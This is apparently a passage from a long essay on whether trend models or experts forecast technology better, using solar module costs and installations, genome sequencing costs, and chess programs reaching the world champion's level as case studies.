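A time horizon that doubles every seven months has a drift of about 1.19, faster than that of any cost in the sample. If the fitted line held at that speed, the volatility would be about 0.92. With seven years of data, the one-standard-deviation error on a two-year forecast would be a factor of about 4.4. A 3.6-month doubling time gives a two-year forecast about nine times higher, a difference of only 1.5 standard deviations. On these assumptions, two years of results might not be enough to tell which doubling time was right. But the assumptions apply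 a pattern found in costs to a different kind of measure, and an AI series that behaved more like transistors would have a much smaller error. A modeller should measure the volatility of the series itself if it has enough data points.

INET Oxford, the institute where Farmer and Lafond did this work, is now extending its forecasting research to the performance and spread of AI.

### What the model leaves out

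All 53 technologies improved significantly over their full records, because Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 others that did not. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster partway through a record would not have known which technologies to drop. The hindcasts therefore show how well the model works for technologies that kept improving, which is an easier problem than the one forecasters face. The original data are probably also biased toward improving technologies, since they come largely from published studies of falling costs.

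Farmer and Lafond note that expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Nuclear power is therefore not an argument for relying on practitioners instead of trend models. Farmer and Lafond think expert opinion is valuable but can be distorted by vested interests and herding, and they recommend using it alongside trend models.

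A *structural break* is a lasting change in the rate at which a series grows or falls. Several technologies in Farmer and Lafond's sample had one, and the resulting forecast errors are among those they measured. Their error range therefore allows for breaks of ordinary size and frequency, but not for a break larger than any in the sample, such as one caused by a war that closes most of the world's chip factories.

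Breaks are also more likely at some stages of a technology's life than at others. *The paradox of faster learning and slower cost reduction as technologies mature*, by Wang, Jakhmola and colleagues, compares the same technologies across phases of growth. As growth went from accelerating to steady, the yearly rate of cost reduction rose in only 6 of 19 cases, while the reduction per doubling of production rose in 10 of 17. A maturing technology's costs can therefore fall more with each doubling but more slowly each year, because doublings take longer.

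A modeller can sometimes predict that a cost will fall more slowly by looking at its parts separately. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the other costs of building a wind farm have not fallen. If turbines were half the total cost, the total would fall by 2% in the first year and by less each year after that, as the turbines' share shrank. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect the cost of wind electricity to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, which a single trend fitted to the total would miss. They suspect that turbines became cheaper partly by becoming larger, which also made them harder to install. An engineer who knew this could have improved the trend model considerably.

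A quantity with a ceiling needs a different model. If 50% of households own a device and the share grows by 30% a year, an exponential trend reaches 110% in three years. Scores on AI tests can't go above 100% either, as *The Price of Progress* (2025) notes. The usual remedy is an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) tested an S-curve on the spread of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Its forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even decades ahead and when made at a point where the technology had reached only 5% of its eventual spread.

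That record comes from technologies that had already matured, and forecasts for a technology still in early growth can be much less certain. For solar power in 2050, the same method gives a 90% range of 18,000 to 290,000 terawatt-hours a year, a 16-fold difference. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, warns against treating S-curves as laws, since they describe how technologies have spread without explaining why.

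## Why did trend models beat energy experts on solar costs?

Farmer and Lafond's 2015 forecast for solar modules came within about 25% of the actual 2023 price. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic comparison of trend models with energy experts, using forecasts of the same costs from about the same years. The trend models did better, although the sample was small.

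### Six technologies, scored in 2019

The researchers compared six energy technologies for which they had both actual costs and earlier expert elicitations. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists them: solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, nuclear electricity, and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. The elicitations in their database date from 2007 to 2016.

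The researchers then made rival forecasts with four trend models, starting from various past years. Each model extended past costs using either Moore's law or Wright's law. They checked the forecasts against the actual cost in 2019, at most ten years after each forecast's starting year.

Both kinds of forecast gave a median and a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which, if well calibrated, contains the true cost nine times out of ten. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports the researchers' finding that the trend models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges, though some of the four models did better than others. The trend models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

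Neither method was very accurate. For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts were higher than the actual cost, so the trend models also underestimated progress. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, as new policies and market forces pushed costs down faster than expected from past trends.

They also warn against concluding that trend models beat experts in most cases. Six technologies is a small sample, and some of the experts' ranges contained the true cost. If the two methods were equally good and the six results were independent, the trend models would still win at least five of the six about 11% of the time. But the results were not independent, because the same climate policies affected several of the technologies in the same years, and this makes a lopsided score more likely to be luck.

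The comparison may also be unfair to the experts, who gave their answers years in advance, whereas the researchers ran the trend models when they already knew that costs had fallen. Hindsight probably did not help much, because such models have few constants to adjust and their forecasts were still too high. A modeller tuning the model to fit the known costs would have corrected that error.

### The IEA and solar installations

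The best-known failure in solar forecasting came from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which misjudged deployment, meaning how much capacity people install each year. A forecaster can be right about cost and wrong about deployment, or the reverse.

Each year the IEA publishes its *World Energy Outlook*, which projects energy use decades ahead. A graph by Auke Hoekstra, which Koomey calls iconic in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, shows the successive projections of annual solar installations. In each edition's central scenario, installations stay close to their level at the time of publication. The next edition's projection starts from a higher level and is flat again.

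The IEA defends these as scenarios, not forecasts. The central one, later renamed the Stated Policies Scenario, is meant to show what would follow from policies governments have already announced. If governments then adopt stronger policies, installations can exceed the scenario without any fault in the model.

This is a reasonable defence of some of the gap, but it doesn't explain the flat line. Koomey says that in the older version of the scenario, governments renew solar policies that would otherwise expire. Installations had grown for a decade under such policies, so he asks why growth would stop at once if the policies continued. Panels should also keep getting cheaper even if annual installations stay level. Suppose the world has 500 gigawatts (GW) of panels and adds 100 GW a year for 20 years. The total grows fivefold, which is 2.3 doublings. If costs fall 20% to 25% with each doubling,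 panels end up 40% to 49% cheaper. It is hard to see why that would attract no extra buyers.

The IEA's scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 is another test because it assumes much stronger policies. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University report in pv magazine that solar installations in the 2022 edition of this scenario peak at 657 GW a year, in 2040. BloombergNEF, a research company, counts 655 GW of installations in 2025. The world came within 2 GW of the peak 15 years early, without all the policies the scenario assumed. The scenario is a plan for reaching a target, and it also relies on other energy sources, but weak policy assumptions can't explain why its solar figures were so low.

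The IEA counts 634 GW of solar installations for 2025, while *Global Solar Market Hits Record 664 GW in 2025* (Kizhakedath, 2026) reports 664 GW. BloombergNEF's count is the most useful to follow because the company also published a series of dated forecasts for 2026 on the same basis.

Lopez, Keiner and Breyer are not neutral judges, because they favour a fully renewable energy system and their university's research puts solar capacity in 2050 at about four times the level in the IEA's net-zero scenario. But in their review of the outlooks from 1993 to 2022, they also found the IEA's projections of total energy demand largely accurate. A detailed model of a sector can evidently give good projections of a slowly changing total and poor ones of a small part of it that is growing exponentially.

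Koomey suspects that the IEA's model caps how much solar and wind power a grid can accept. He and his colleagues had found such caps in a US government energy model, and those caps held back wind power even in scenarios with high carbon taxes.

Specialists did better when they forecast only a few months ahead. According to pv magazine's *US studies show 2050 cost forecasts for solar, wind and batteries*, BloombergNEF's first-quarter forecasts have averaged about 10% below actual installations since 2011. A 10% error in total installations is a larger error in their growth. If installations rise from 100 to 130, for example, a forecast 10% too low is 117, which captures only a little more than half of the increase.

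### Why the experts were too cautious

One reason is that experts tend to give ranges that are too narrow. Meng and colleagues also compared forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, and the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the trend models'. A trend model's range is based on the size of past fluctuations, including those nobody predicted, whereas an expert has to imagine how a forecast could fail and can easily overlook some possibilities.

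Concern for their reputations also discourages experts from forecasting steep falls in cost. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in a cost within ten years, even though solar costs have fallen that fast. With the drift and volatility that Farmer and Lafond measured for solar modules, the error formula for their trend model puts the probability of a fall of at least 80% in ten years at about 13%, or about 20% after allowing for autocorrelation. The model's 90% range should therefore include an 80% fall.

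Experts also know a lot about what could go wrong. In early 2021, a shortage of polysilicon, the purified silicon used in panels, pushed up solar prices after years of decline. Gambhir warned that prices might hit a floor. But according to Caixin Global (2026), polysilicon prices fell by 76% between 2021 and 2025, and module prices fell by 62%. The shortage had given way to severe overcapacity, which drove prices down, so production costs probably fell by less than prices did.

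An expert can describe an obstacle like this in detail, but usually can't describe the improvements that will overcome it, because nobody has made them yet. A trend model accounts for the current shortage only through its effect on the latest price, but its data also include how costs moved through earlier shortages. AI researchers face the same difficulty as the energy experts when they know what limits today's models and have to guess how long it will take to fix.

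Experts may be better at describing a technology than at forecasting its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Sievert et al., 2024) describes a way to use expert descriptions to estimate experience rates, the percentages by which costs fall with each doubling of production. The researchers asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much customisation they needed. They then converted these ratings into experience rates, using data on how fast costs had fallen for technologies of each type. When they tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with actual costs.

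### Why solar panels suit trend models

Solar panels are small, standardised and mass-produced. The 655 GW installed in 2025 amount to roughly 1.3 billion panels of about 500 watts each. By contrast, the world has a little over 400 working nuclear reactors, and each can take a decade to build.

These numbers affect how well a trend predicts costs. A panel maker can try a change on one production line and see within weeks whether it works. A failure at one factory barely affects the world average, so the cost series is fairly smooth. Panels in Spain are also much like panels in Chile, so a single series can describe the whole industry. Reactors differ in design, site and regulation, so the cost of one is a much weaker guide to the cost of the next.

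For 2030 too, the trend models in Meng and colleagues' study forecast lower costs than the experts did for more modular technologies, which consist of many small identical units, and higher costs for less modular ones. If modularity speeds up learning, the experts expected too little difference between the two groups.

*Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* points out that energy technologies that come in small units spread faster because each purchase needs less money and carries less risk. But their growth is particularly hard to project because it also depends on many non-technical factors that vary between countries.

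Forecasters can deal with this by forecasting costs separately for each possible deployment path. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way and colleagues (2022) did this for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, using a method that had passed hindcasts on more than 50 technologies. They compared three scenarios for the energy system and found that a rapid switch to clean energy would probably save many trillions of dollars over continuing to rely on fossil fuels, even without counting the climate benefits.

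Like the IEA's outlooks, these are scenarios and don't predict how much solar power the world will build, but they link the cost to the quantity built. A low-cost forecast includes the amount of production it requires, so a reader can check whether that production is happening.

### Where forecasters expected too much

Lowering expert cost forecasts for every clean technology, as the solar record alone might suggest, would have gone badly wrong for green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results of its 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters made forecasts for 2024.

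| Question for 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, dollars per kg | 3.50 | 4.50 | 7.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen cost more than twice what the experts expected, and machines that remove CO₂ directly from the air captured one-sixtieth of the amount they expected. The superforecasters were also far too optimistic, but less so. Both technologies were at an early stage, so forecasters may have relied more on published plans and targets than they would have for a product with a long commercial record.

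A trend modeller would have had trouble with hydrogen as well. Electrolysers have a short history, and *The structure of technological learning* finds that reasonable models with the same learning rate can give very different cost projections. The modeller has to decide whose production firms learn from. Suppose costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production, and world production grows eightfold while European production only doubles. If European firms learn from everyone, their costs fall to 51% of the starting level. If they learn only from European production, their costs fall to 80%.

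Success in an earlier period didn't guarantee success later either. Meng and colleagues' six technologies included both types of electrolysis cell, and five of the six were cheaper in 2019 than the median forecasts, so at least one type of cell must have beaten expectations. But the cell is only part of the cost of hydrogen, which also includes the electricity and the rest of the plant.

Forecasters have also underestimated the costs of large construction projects. The US nuclear forecasts that Farmer and Lafond mention stayed far too low for decades, despite repeated feedback. The British government had a similar problem with offshore wind in September 2023, when it used cost forecasts to set the highest price it would guarantee to developers in an auction. The price was too low, and no offshore wind developer bid, according to the Clean Air Task Force (2023).

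These cases suggest that energy experts err in both directions. They underestimated progress in a mass-produced technology with a long record of falling costs, and overestimated it in young technologies and large one-off projects. A plausible explanation is that they expected roughly moderate progress everywhere. If so, a measured trend, where a good one exists, is most valuable for technologies that progress much faster or slower than that.

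### The 2026 fall in installations

Solar deployment has now also broken from its trend. BloombergNEF expects the world to install 556 GW in 2026, 15% less than in 2025. The IEA, using its own count, expects a 14% fall, as Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft*. China accounts for the entire decline. BloombergNEF expects installations to drop from 383 GW to 243 GW there and rise 15%, from 272 GW to 313 GW, in the rest of the world.

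China's solar boom is slowing mainly because the country changed how it pays for solar power. Developers used to receive a fixed price. Patel (2026), in *Chart: Why China's solar boom is slowing down*, explains that the government announced a new system in February 2025 for projects completed from June. It guarantees a price for only a certain amount of capacity, and that price has so far been much lower than before. Other projects have to find buyers on the open market, where midday prices have collapsed in provinces with a lot of solar power. Developers rushed to beat the deadline, and China installed more than six times as much solar capacity in May 2025 as in June. Many developers have since postponed projects because the expected returns are now too low.

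Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) gives BloombergNEF's successive forecasts for 2026, so we can check who predicted the fall. The percentages in the table compare each forecast with 2025.

| Date of forecast | World, GW | Change | China, GW | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 649 | −1% | 341 | −11% |
| August 2026 | 649 | −1% | about 311 | −19% |
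| October 2026 | 584 | −11% | 271 | −29% |
| 30 November 2026 | 556 | −15% | 243 | −37% |

In December 2025, BloombergNEF forecast the first fall in annual solar installations in records going back to 2000, according to Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says*. If the latest figure of 556 GW holds, the company got the direction right, but its forecast was 17% too high. Repeating the 2025 total would have been 18% too high, so the company's detailed knowledge of the market improved the number very little. Its forecast would still have beaten a growth trend, because extending growth of 10% a year would have given about 720 GW, which is 30% too high.

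The warning was not especially early either. The Chinese reform had been public since February 2025, but BloombergNEF published its most optimistic outlook for 2030 in the middle of that year. It has since cut the 2030 figure by more than 200 GW. It also kept its world forecast for 2026 at 649 GW in August, although official Chinese figures had shown installations down 56% in March and 79% in April compared with a year earlier. Those comparisons exaggerated the decline, because the rush had already raised installations in spring 2025. BloombergNEF lowered its forecast for China in August, but it offset the cut by raising its forecast for the rest of the world.

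People inside the Chinese industry came closer on the size of the fall. In February 2026, Caixin Global reported a forecast that Chinese installations would fall by 24% to 43%, which Patel attributes to the China Photovoltaic Industry Association. That range includes BloombergNEF's latest estimate of 37%. This counts in favour of practitioners, although the association had two more months of information than BloombergNEF had in December. The association's range may also prove too optimistic. By the middle of the year, several market sources in OPIS's *China's Solar Slowdown Deepens as Weak Installations Pressure Prices* doubted that China would reach even the lower end. In June, the consultant David Fishman suggested a total that would put the official count about 60% below 2025.

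China accounted for 58% of installations in 2025, so a decision by its government could break the world trend. A trend in AI investment is similarly vulnerable because a handful of companies do most of the spending. Price trends can break in the same way. The median price of a solar module in the United States rose by 35% between July and October 2026, ahead of import measures due in December, and American buyers now pay about three times the European price. A trend fitted to world module prices would not have predicted this.

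BloombergNEF also blames saturation. In several large markets, grid operators increasingly have to switch solar farms off when the sun is strongest, and the power they do accept sells for less. Koomey suspected that the IEA's model included a similar limit. If he was right, the agency's modellers had identified a real obstacle but applied it many years before it stopped growth.

Mainstream forecasters now expect annual solar installations to stay level. The IEA expects the world to add 3,600 GW between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*), and its forecast for installations in 2030 is within 1% of its count for 2025. BloombergNEF expects 658 GW in 2030, almost the same as in 2025. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, citing solar power's rapid growth and low cost, expected the market to reach 1,000 GW a year sometime between 2025 and 2030. That would require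 installations to grow by about 16% a year from the 2026 level.

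## Who foresaw the fall in the cost of genome sequencing?

Genome sequencing is a harder test for trend models than solar modules, which became cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades. The cost of sequencing fell at three very different rates in about 20 years. Sequencing a genome means reading the order of the chemical units, called bases, in an organism's DNA. A human genome has about three billion bases.

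The standard record of sequencing costs comes from the National Human Genome Research Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The institute tracked costs at the large sequencing centres it funded, and two of its staff, Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, give the full series in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*.

| Period | Cost per genome at the start | Cost at the end | Average yearly fall |
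|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 35% |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 82% |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 | $525 | 22% |

Even 22% overstates the usual pace of decline in the last period, because a large part of the fall came between April and July 2015, when the cost dropped from $4,211 to $1,363 as centres adopted a new system from Illumina. From October 2015 the cost fell by only about 12% a year. The series stops in May 2022. Advertised prices have since fallen to about $80, according to the trade publication Front Line Genomics, but an advertised price may cover much less than NHGRI's figures, which include labour, chemicals, equipment and overheads, though not the development of new technology or most of the data analysis.

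### A new way of reading DNA

Until October 2007, the series covers only the Sanger method. A Sanger machine makes copies of a DNA fragment that stop at different bases, then sorts the copies by length to work out the order of the bases. It handles about a hundred fragments at a time. The newer machines fix millions of fragments to a surface and read them in parallel, one base at a time, as an enzyme copies them.

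In a talk for reporters, Schloss (2010) compared sequencing machines from 2003 and 2007. The 2003 machine, which used the Sanger method, read about 1.8 million bases a day and would have taken 26 years to sequence one human genome. The 2007 machine read a billion bases in two and a half days, more than 200 times as fast.

The new machines read much shorter stretches, which are harder to place correctly, so the institute assumed that they had to read each part of the genome 30 times instead of six. This number is called the *coverage*, and it enters the cost directly:

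cost per genome = cost per million bases × 3,000 × coverage

The cost of sequencing a human genome can be estimated by multiplying the cost per megabase by the genome's length, about 3,000 megabases, and by the average number of times each base is read. In October 2007 this was $397.09 × 3,000 × 6, or $7.15 million. In April 2008 it was $15.03 × 3,000 × 30, or $1.35 million. The cost per base had fallen 26-fold in six months, but the cost per genome had fallen only about fivefold because each base was now read 30 times instead of 6.

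Part of that suddenness comes from how the institute calculated costs. Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* that it often collected data on new machines before the centres used them in production, but left those data out of the series until January 2008. The later figures are also for an easier task, because they assume that a laboratory can line up its short reads against an existing human genome instead of assembling one from scratch.

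### What a trend line would have predicted

A trend modeller could have forecast the cost by extending an average yearly change from the latest value. In October 2006, the cost had fallen by an average of 35% a year since 2001. By October 2012, the average fall was 58% a year over the whole record and 75% over the last five years. The table compares the forecasts based on these three rates with what happened.

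| Date | 2006 line | 2012 line, whole record | 2012 line, last five years | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | $2.8 million | – | – | $70,333 |
| October 2012 | $773,000 | – | – | $6,618 |
| October 2015 | $210,000 | $496 | $100 | $1,245 |
| May 2022 | $12,000 | $1.68 | $0.01 | $525 |

The 2006 trend line was 40 times too high after three years and more than 100 times too high after six. It would not have reached $1,000 until early 2028. The 2012 lines were too low, and the one that relied on recent data implied that sequencing a human genome would cost one cent.

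A modeller in 2012 could have done much better by extrapolating from only the previous year, when the cost fell by 15%. The forecast for May 2022 would have been $1,470, within a factor of three of the actual cost. But in 2006 the same rule would have given a forecast for 2009 that was 65 times too high, which is worse than the forecast from the full record. A modeller could not have told from the series alone which stretch of the past to use.

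The error range would not have helped in 2006 either. Costs had fallen so steadily that the error formula for a random walk with drift gives a standard error of only about a factor of 1.5 over three years. The range became realistic for a break only after the steep fall had raised the measured volatility. By 2012 it was wide enough that the 300-fold miss for 2022 was within two standard deviations.

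### Carlson's curves

Rob Carlson, then a research fellow at the Molecular Sciences Institute in Berkeley, began documenting the trend in 2000, when he collected figures for an essay on biotechnology in 2050. Carlson (2022) recalls phoning people for rough estimates and searching technical notes for data on machines. When he submitted the results to a journal, a reviewer objected that they were "unaware of any data suggesting that sequencing is improving exponentially". The paper came out in 2003, and its graphs became known as Carlson curves.

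Carlson worked among biologists, but his curves are trend modelling. They correctly showed that progress was exponential when some experts doubted it, but they were a poor guide to the rate. In his data, the cost per base fell from 25 cents in 2000 to 5 cents in 2003. If it had kept falling fivefold every three years, it would have reached 0.2 cents in 2009, but his figure for that year is 250 times lower. This extrapolation is a reconstruction and shouldn't be held against Carlson, who had warned companies and governments against using the data to forecast.

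Carlson eventually tried it himself, with open misgivings. In June 2008, he wrote in *"Learning Curves" and Genomics* (Carlson, 2008) that new technologies might make costs fall faster and that he did not expect them to slow progress. He was right for about three years but did not foresee the slowdown that followed. Neither did Physics Today (2010), which reported that the exponential growth of sequencing "shows no signs of abating".

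Yet the same 2008 post gives two good reasons to expect slower progress, though Carlson didn't turn them into a forecast. The first is the cost of labour. If a technician costs $300 a day and sequences one genome a day, wages make up 30% of the cost of a $1,000 genome, and cheaper machines don't reduce them. The second is a lack of competition, because Carlson thought prices would stay high until several suppliers had suitable machines. Illumina later came to dominate, and at the start of 2013 the institute stopped collecting figures on two rival systems. The cost barely changed over the next two years. That timing fits Carlson's argument but doesn't prove it.

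### The $100,000 and $1,000 genomes

The best dated forecast by practitioners came in February 2004, when sequencing a mammalian genome cost $10 million to $50 million. The institute invited researchers to apply for two sets of grants, one to cut the cost to $100,000 in about five years and the other to $1,000 in about ten. "I think the science is ready," Jeffery Schloss, who directed the programme, said in Anderson's *NIH offers $1000 genome grant*.

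The institute arrived at these numbers by considering each method separately. NIH's *Near-Term Technology Development for Genome Sequencing* (2004) describes what it expected:

- The Sanger method could halve in cost a few more times, to a realistic minimum of perhaps $5 million.
- Machines that read DNA while copying it could cut costs 100-fold, and early commercial versions might be possible within five years.
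- A 10,000-fold cut would need basic research and might take as long as ten years. The likeliest-looking candidate was the nanopore, a tiny hole that reads a DNA strand as it passes through.

For a fair comparison, a trend modeller should start from the same date. The cost had fallen by 40% a year between September 2001 and January 2004, and the table extends that rate.

| Date | Institute's target | Trend line from January 2004 | Actual |
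|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | $100,000 | $2.2 million | $232,735 |
| January 2014 | $1,000 | $170,000 | $4,008 |

The targets were too low by factors of 2.3 and 4, while the trend line was too high by factors of about 10 and 42. The cost fell below $100,000 in October 2009, eight months late, and below $1,000 in February 2019, five years late. The institute also described its goals as 100-fold and 10,000-fold reductions. Starting from $28.8 million in January 2004, the cost fell 100-fold on time and 10,000-fold about a year and a half late.

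The institute was right about how the 100-fold cut would happen, but later versions of the same kind of machine also delivered most of the 10,000-fold cut. The first commercial nanopore sequencer didn't arrive until 2015, though the institute had said that nanopores were almost certainly not the only route. The institute's estimate of the minimum cost of Sanger sequencing was never fully tested, because the centres switched methods when the cost was still $7.1 million. The estimate was still useful in 2004 because a trend line has no minimum, so a modeller could not have learned from one that further progress depended on a different machine.

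These scores are somewhat generous. NIH's *Revolutionary Genome Sequencing Technologies* (2004) set the ultimate goal of assembling a genome from scratch, to the standard of the 2002 draft of the mouse genome. NIH also wanted cheap re-sequencing against an existing genome, and expected that sooner. The cost series since 2008 measures only re-sequencing, so Wetterstrand and LoTempio call the $1,000 genome "really the $1000 alignment".

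### Predicting a target and carrying it out

The institute helped bring the cost down. Its programme awarded about $220 million, according to Worth, and the institute also paid for much of the large-scale sequencing that created a market for better machines. Schloss, in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond*, writes that the programme helped fund versions of nearly all the newer commercial sequencing technologies. Oxford Nanopore, which sold the first nanopore sequencer, received no direct funding but licensed work by the institute's grantees.

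So the institute both predicted the fall and helped to cause it, though how much it contributed is hard to say. The machines it part-funded might have been built anyway, and the copying methods could already read up to 100 bases in early 2004, before any of these grants. Schloss is also describing the success of his own programme. A reasonable guess is that the grants made the new machines arrive sooner, but we can't observe what would have happened without them.

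Forecasts by people with this kind of control need to be judged separately because they are partly promises. A builder who says that a house will be ready by June can hire more workers if the job falls behind. Finishing on time is evidence that he can plan and pay for a house, but much weaker evidence that he can predict house prices. Similarly, the institute's success is a reason to trust its forecasts about technologies it funds and understands, but it is little evidence of skill at forecasting things it can't influence.

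Control can also make a forecast less trustworthy. A funder has reason to choose an ambitious target, since the target attracts applicants and missing it does the funder little harm. People also remember targets that were met, such as the $1,000 genome, better than those that were missed, so a fair test would score every target a funder set. The institute's other well-known success is the Human Genome Project, which produced the first human genome sequence. Planners in 1988 proposed spending $3 billion over 15 years, and the project took 13 years and $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. A workshop in 1985 had first estimated about $100 million. Wetterstrand and LoTempio put the cost of the finished sequence alone at about $450 million, so the 1985 estimate was several times too low even for that part of the project. The 1988 planners had a fuller design, and the project's managers could then adjust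 the work to fit the budget.

An outsider in 2005 could have learned from the institute's plans without accepting its dates. The institute's reasoning and the names of some of the firms involved were public, whereas much of what AI companies know about their unreleased methods is not. GEN (2005) reported in March that 454 Life Sciences was among those with grants to develop a $100,000 genome. A trend modeller who followed up that report could have kept the existing 40% yearly fall as one scenario and added another in which a new type of machine cut the cost 100-fold. When the cost series broke from its old trend in January 2008, the new figure came from 454's machines.

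## Who foresaw computers beating people at chess and Go?

IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match in May 1997. AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of all time, in March 2016. Forecasters had been predicting when computers would win at chess for 40 years, and at Go for about ten. Chess programs reached the champion's level after about 20 years of improving one basic method, whereas Go programs succeeded through a change of method, as genome sequencing did.

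### The first predictions

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. Simon's email *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998) says they announced this at a meeting in 1957 and published it in 1958. They based the forecast on what programs could already do and "the speed with which research in this field is progressing", as quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). One program played decent checkers at the time, and several others knew "the rudiments of chess". The forecast was 30 years too early. Simon and Newell had only an impression of how fast their own field was moving, with no series of measurements to extend.

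A similar forecast by the AI researcher John McCarthy led to a bet in 1968. As Levy and Newborn (1982) recount in *The Levy Bet*, the chess player David Levy bet McCarthy £500 that no computer would beat him within ten years, and another AI researcher, Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side. Levy won in 1978 by defeating the program CHESS 4.7 in Toronto, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. He lost 0–4 to the computer Deep Thought in December 1989, although the Chessprogramming wiki describes him as rusty by then. McCarthy and Michie were about 11 years too early.

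### Why chess suited extrapolation

Chess has a single rating scale for people and programs. The difference between two players' ratings, d, gives the score that the stronger one should expect per game, counting a draw as half a point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A trend modeller watching chess ratings in 1978 would have backed Levy against CHESS 4.7. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of 76%. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) puts an average club player at around 1500 and international masters, Levy's rank, above 2400. CHESS 4.7 belonged to a family of programs that passed 2000 only in 1979, so its expected score against an international master in 1978 was about 9%.

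The ratings also rose fairly steadily. A chart in Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998) runs from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, an average of about 46 points a year. Much of this rise came from faster computers. A chess program examines its possible moves, the replies to each and so on, then scores the positions at the end. Each half-move that it looks ahead is a *ply*. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), who built Deep Thought, explain that a typical position offers about 38 moves. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning drops a move as soon as another is certain to be better, which cuts the growth per ply from 38-fold to about sixfold. In the 1970s, programmers found that each extra ply added about 200 rating points. Together these figures give a rule of thumb:

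rating gain = 200 × log(speed-up) / log(6)

Doubling a chess computer's speed lets it search 0.39 ply deeper (a ply is one move by one player), which adds 77 points to its rating. If speed doubles every two years, its rating should rise by nearly 40 points a year, which accounts for most of the actual increase.

Better software accounts for some of the rest, but estimates of its share differ. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) attributes only 12% of chess programs' progress to algorithmic improvement independent of computing power. Katja Grace's 2013 study, summarised in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware to progress in several fields, including chess and Go. For the two games, she credited software with all the progress that hardware could not explain, and she suggested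 treating her estimates as optimistic.

The rule of thumb was less accurate near the top level of play. Deep Thought searched 750,000 positions a second and played at about 2600. Hsu and colleagues planned a successor that would search a billion positions a second, and calculated that it would play at 3400, about 500 points above Kasparov's record. Deep Blue reached 200 million, according to Hsu's article *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007). That was 267 times Deep Thought's speed, so the rule implies a gain of about 620 points and a score of 86% against Kasparov. Deep Blue scored 58%, which corresponds to a gain of about 360 points, or 115 per ply. Six games are a small sample, but the shortfall is probably real, because some of the 360 points came from better chess knowledge in the program. A plausible reason for the diminishing returns is that searching deeper changes the chosen move less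 and less often.

If each extra ply of search added 115 rating points and computer speed doubled every two years, a machine rated 2600 in 1990 would have needed until about 2003 to match Kasparov. Deep Blue arrived sooner because Hsu designed chips that did nothing but chess, and IBM paid for 480 of them. His machines doubled in speed about every 13 months between 1988 and 1997. Anyone who extended the ratings in a straight line misjudged both hardware progress and the rating gains from deeper search, but the two errors largely cancelled out.

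### Chess forecasts from the 1980s

Most of the dated forecasts from this period survive in a discussion on Usenet, an early internet forum, held four years before Deep Blue's win. In *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, Phelps and Whitley (1993) report two results from a 1991 book by Levy and Monty Newborn. In 1986, Levy extrapolated programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985 to estimate when they would reach the world champion's level. At a 1989 computer chess championship in Edmonton, 43 computer scientists and strong players each predicted the year a program would beat the champion.

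| Forecaster | Made in | Method | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Impression of the pace of research | By 1967 | 30 years too early |
| Levy | 1986 | Trend in ratings | 1994 | 3 years too early |
| Levy | 1989 | Not stated | 2014 | 17 years too late |
| Hsu | 1989 | Not stated | 1994 | 3 years too early |
| Edmonton group | 1989 | Survey | Median about 2000 | 3 years too late |
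| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | Link between speed and rating, plans for their own machine | "perhaps as soon as 1992" | 5 years too early |
| Ray Kurzweil | 1990 | Growth in computing power | By 1998 | Correct, with a year to spare |
| Robert Hyatt | 1993 | Study of programs' weaknesses | 2010–2020 | 13 to 23 years too late |

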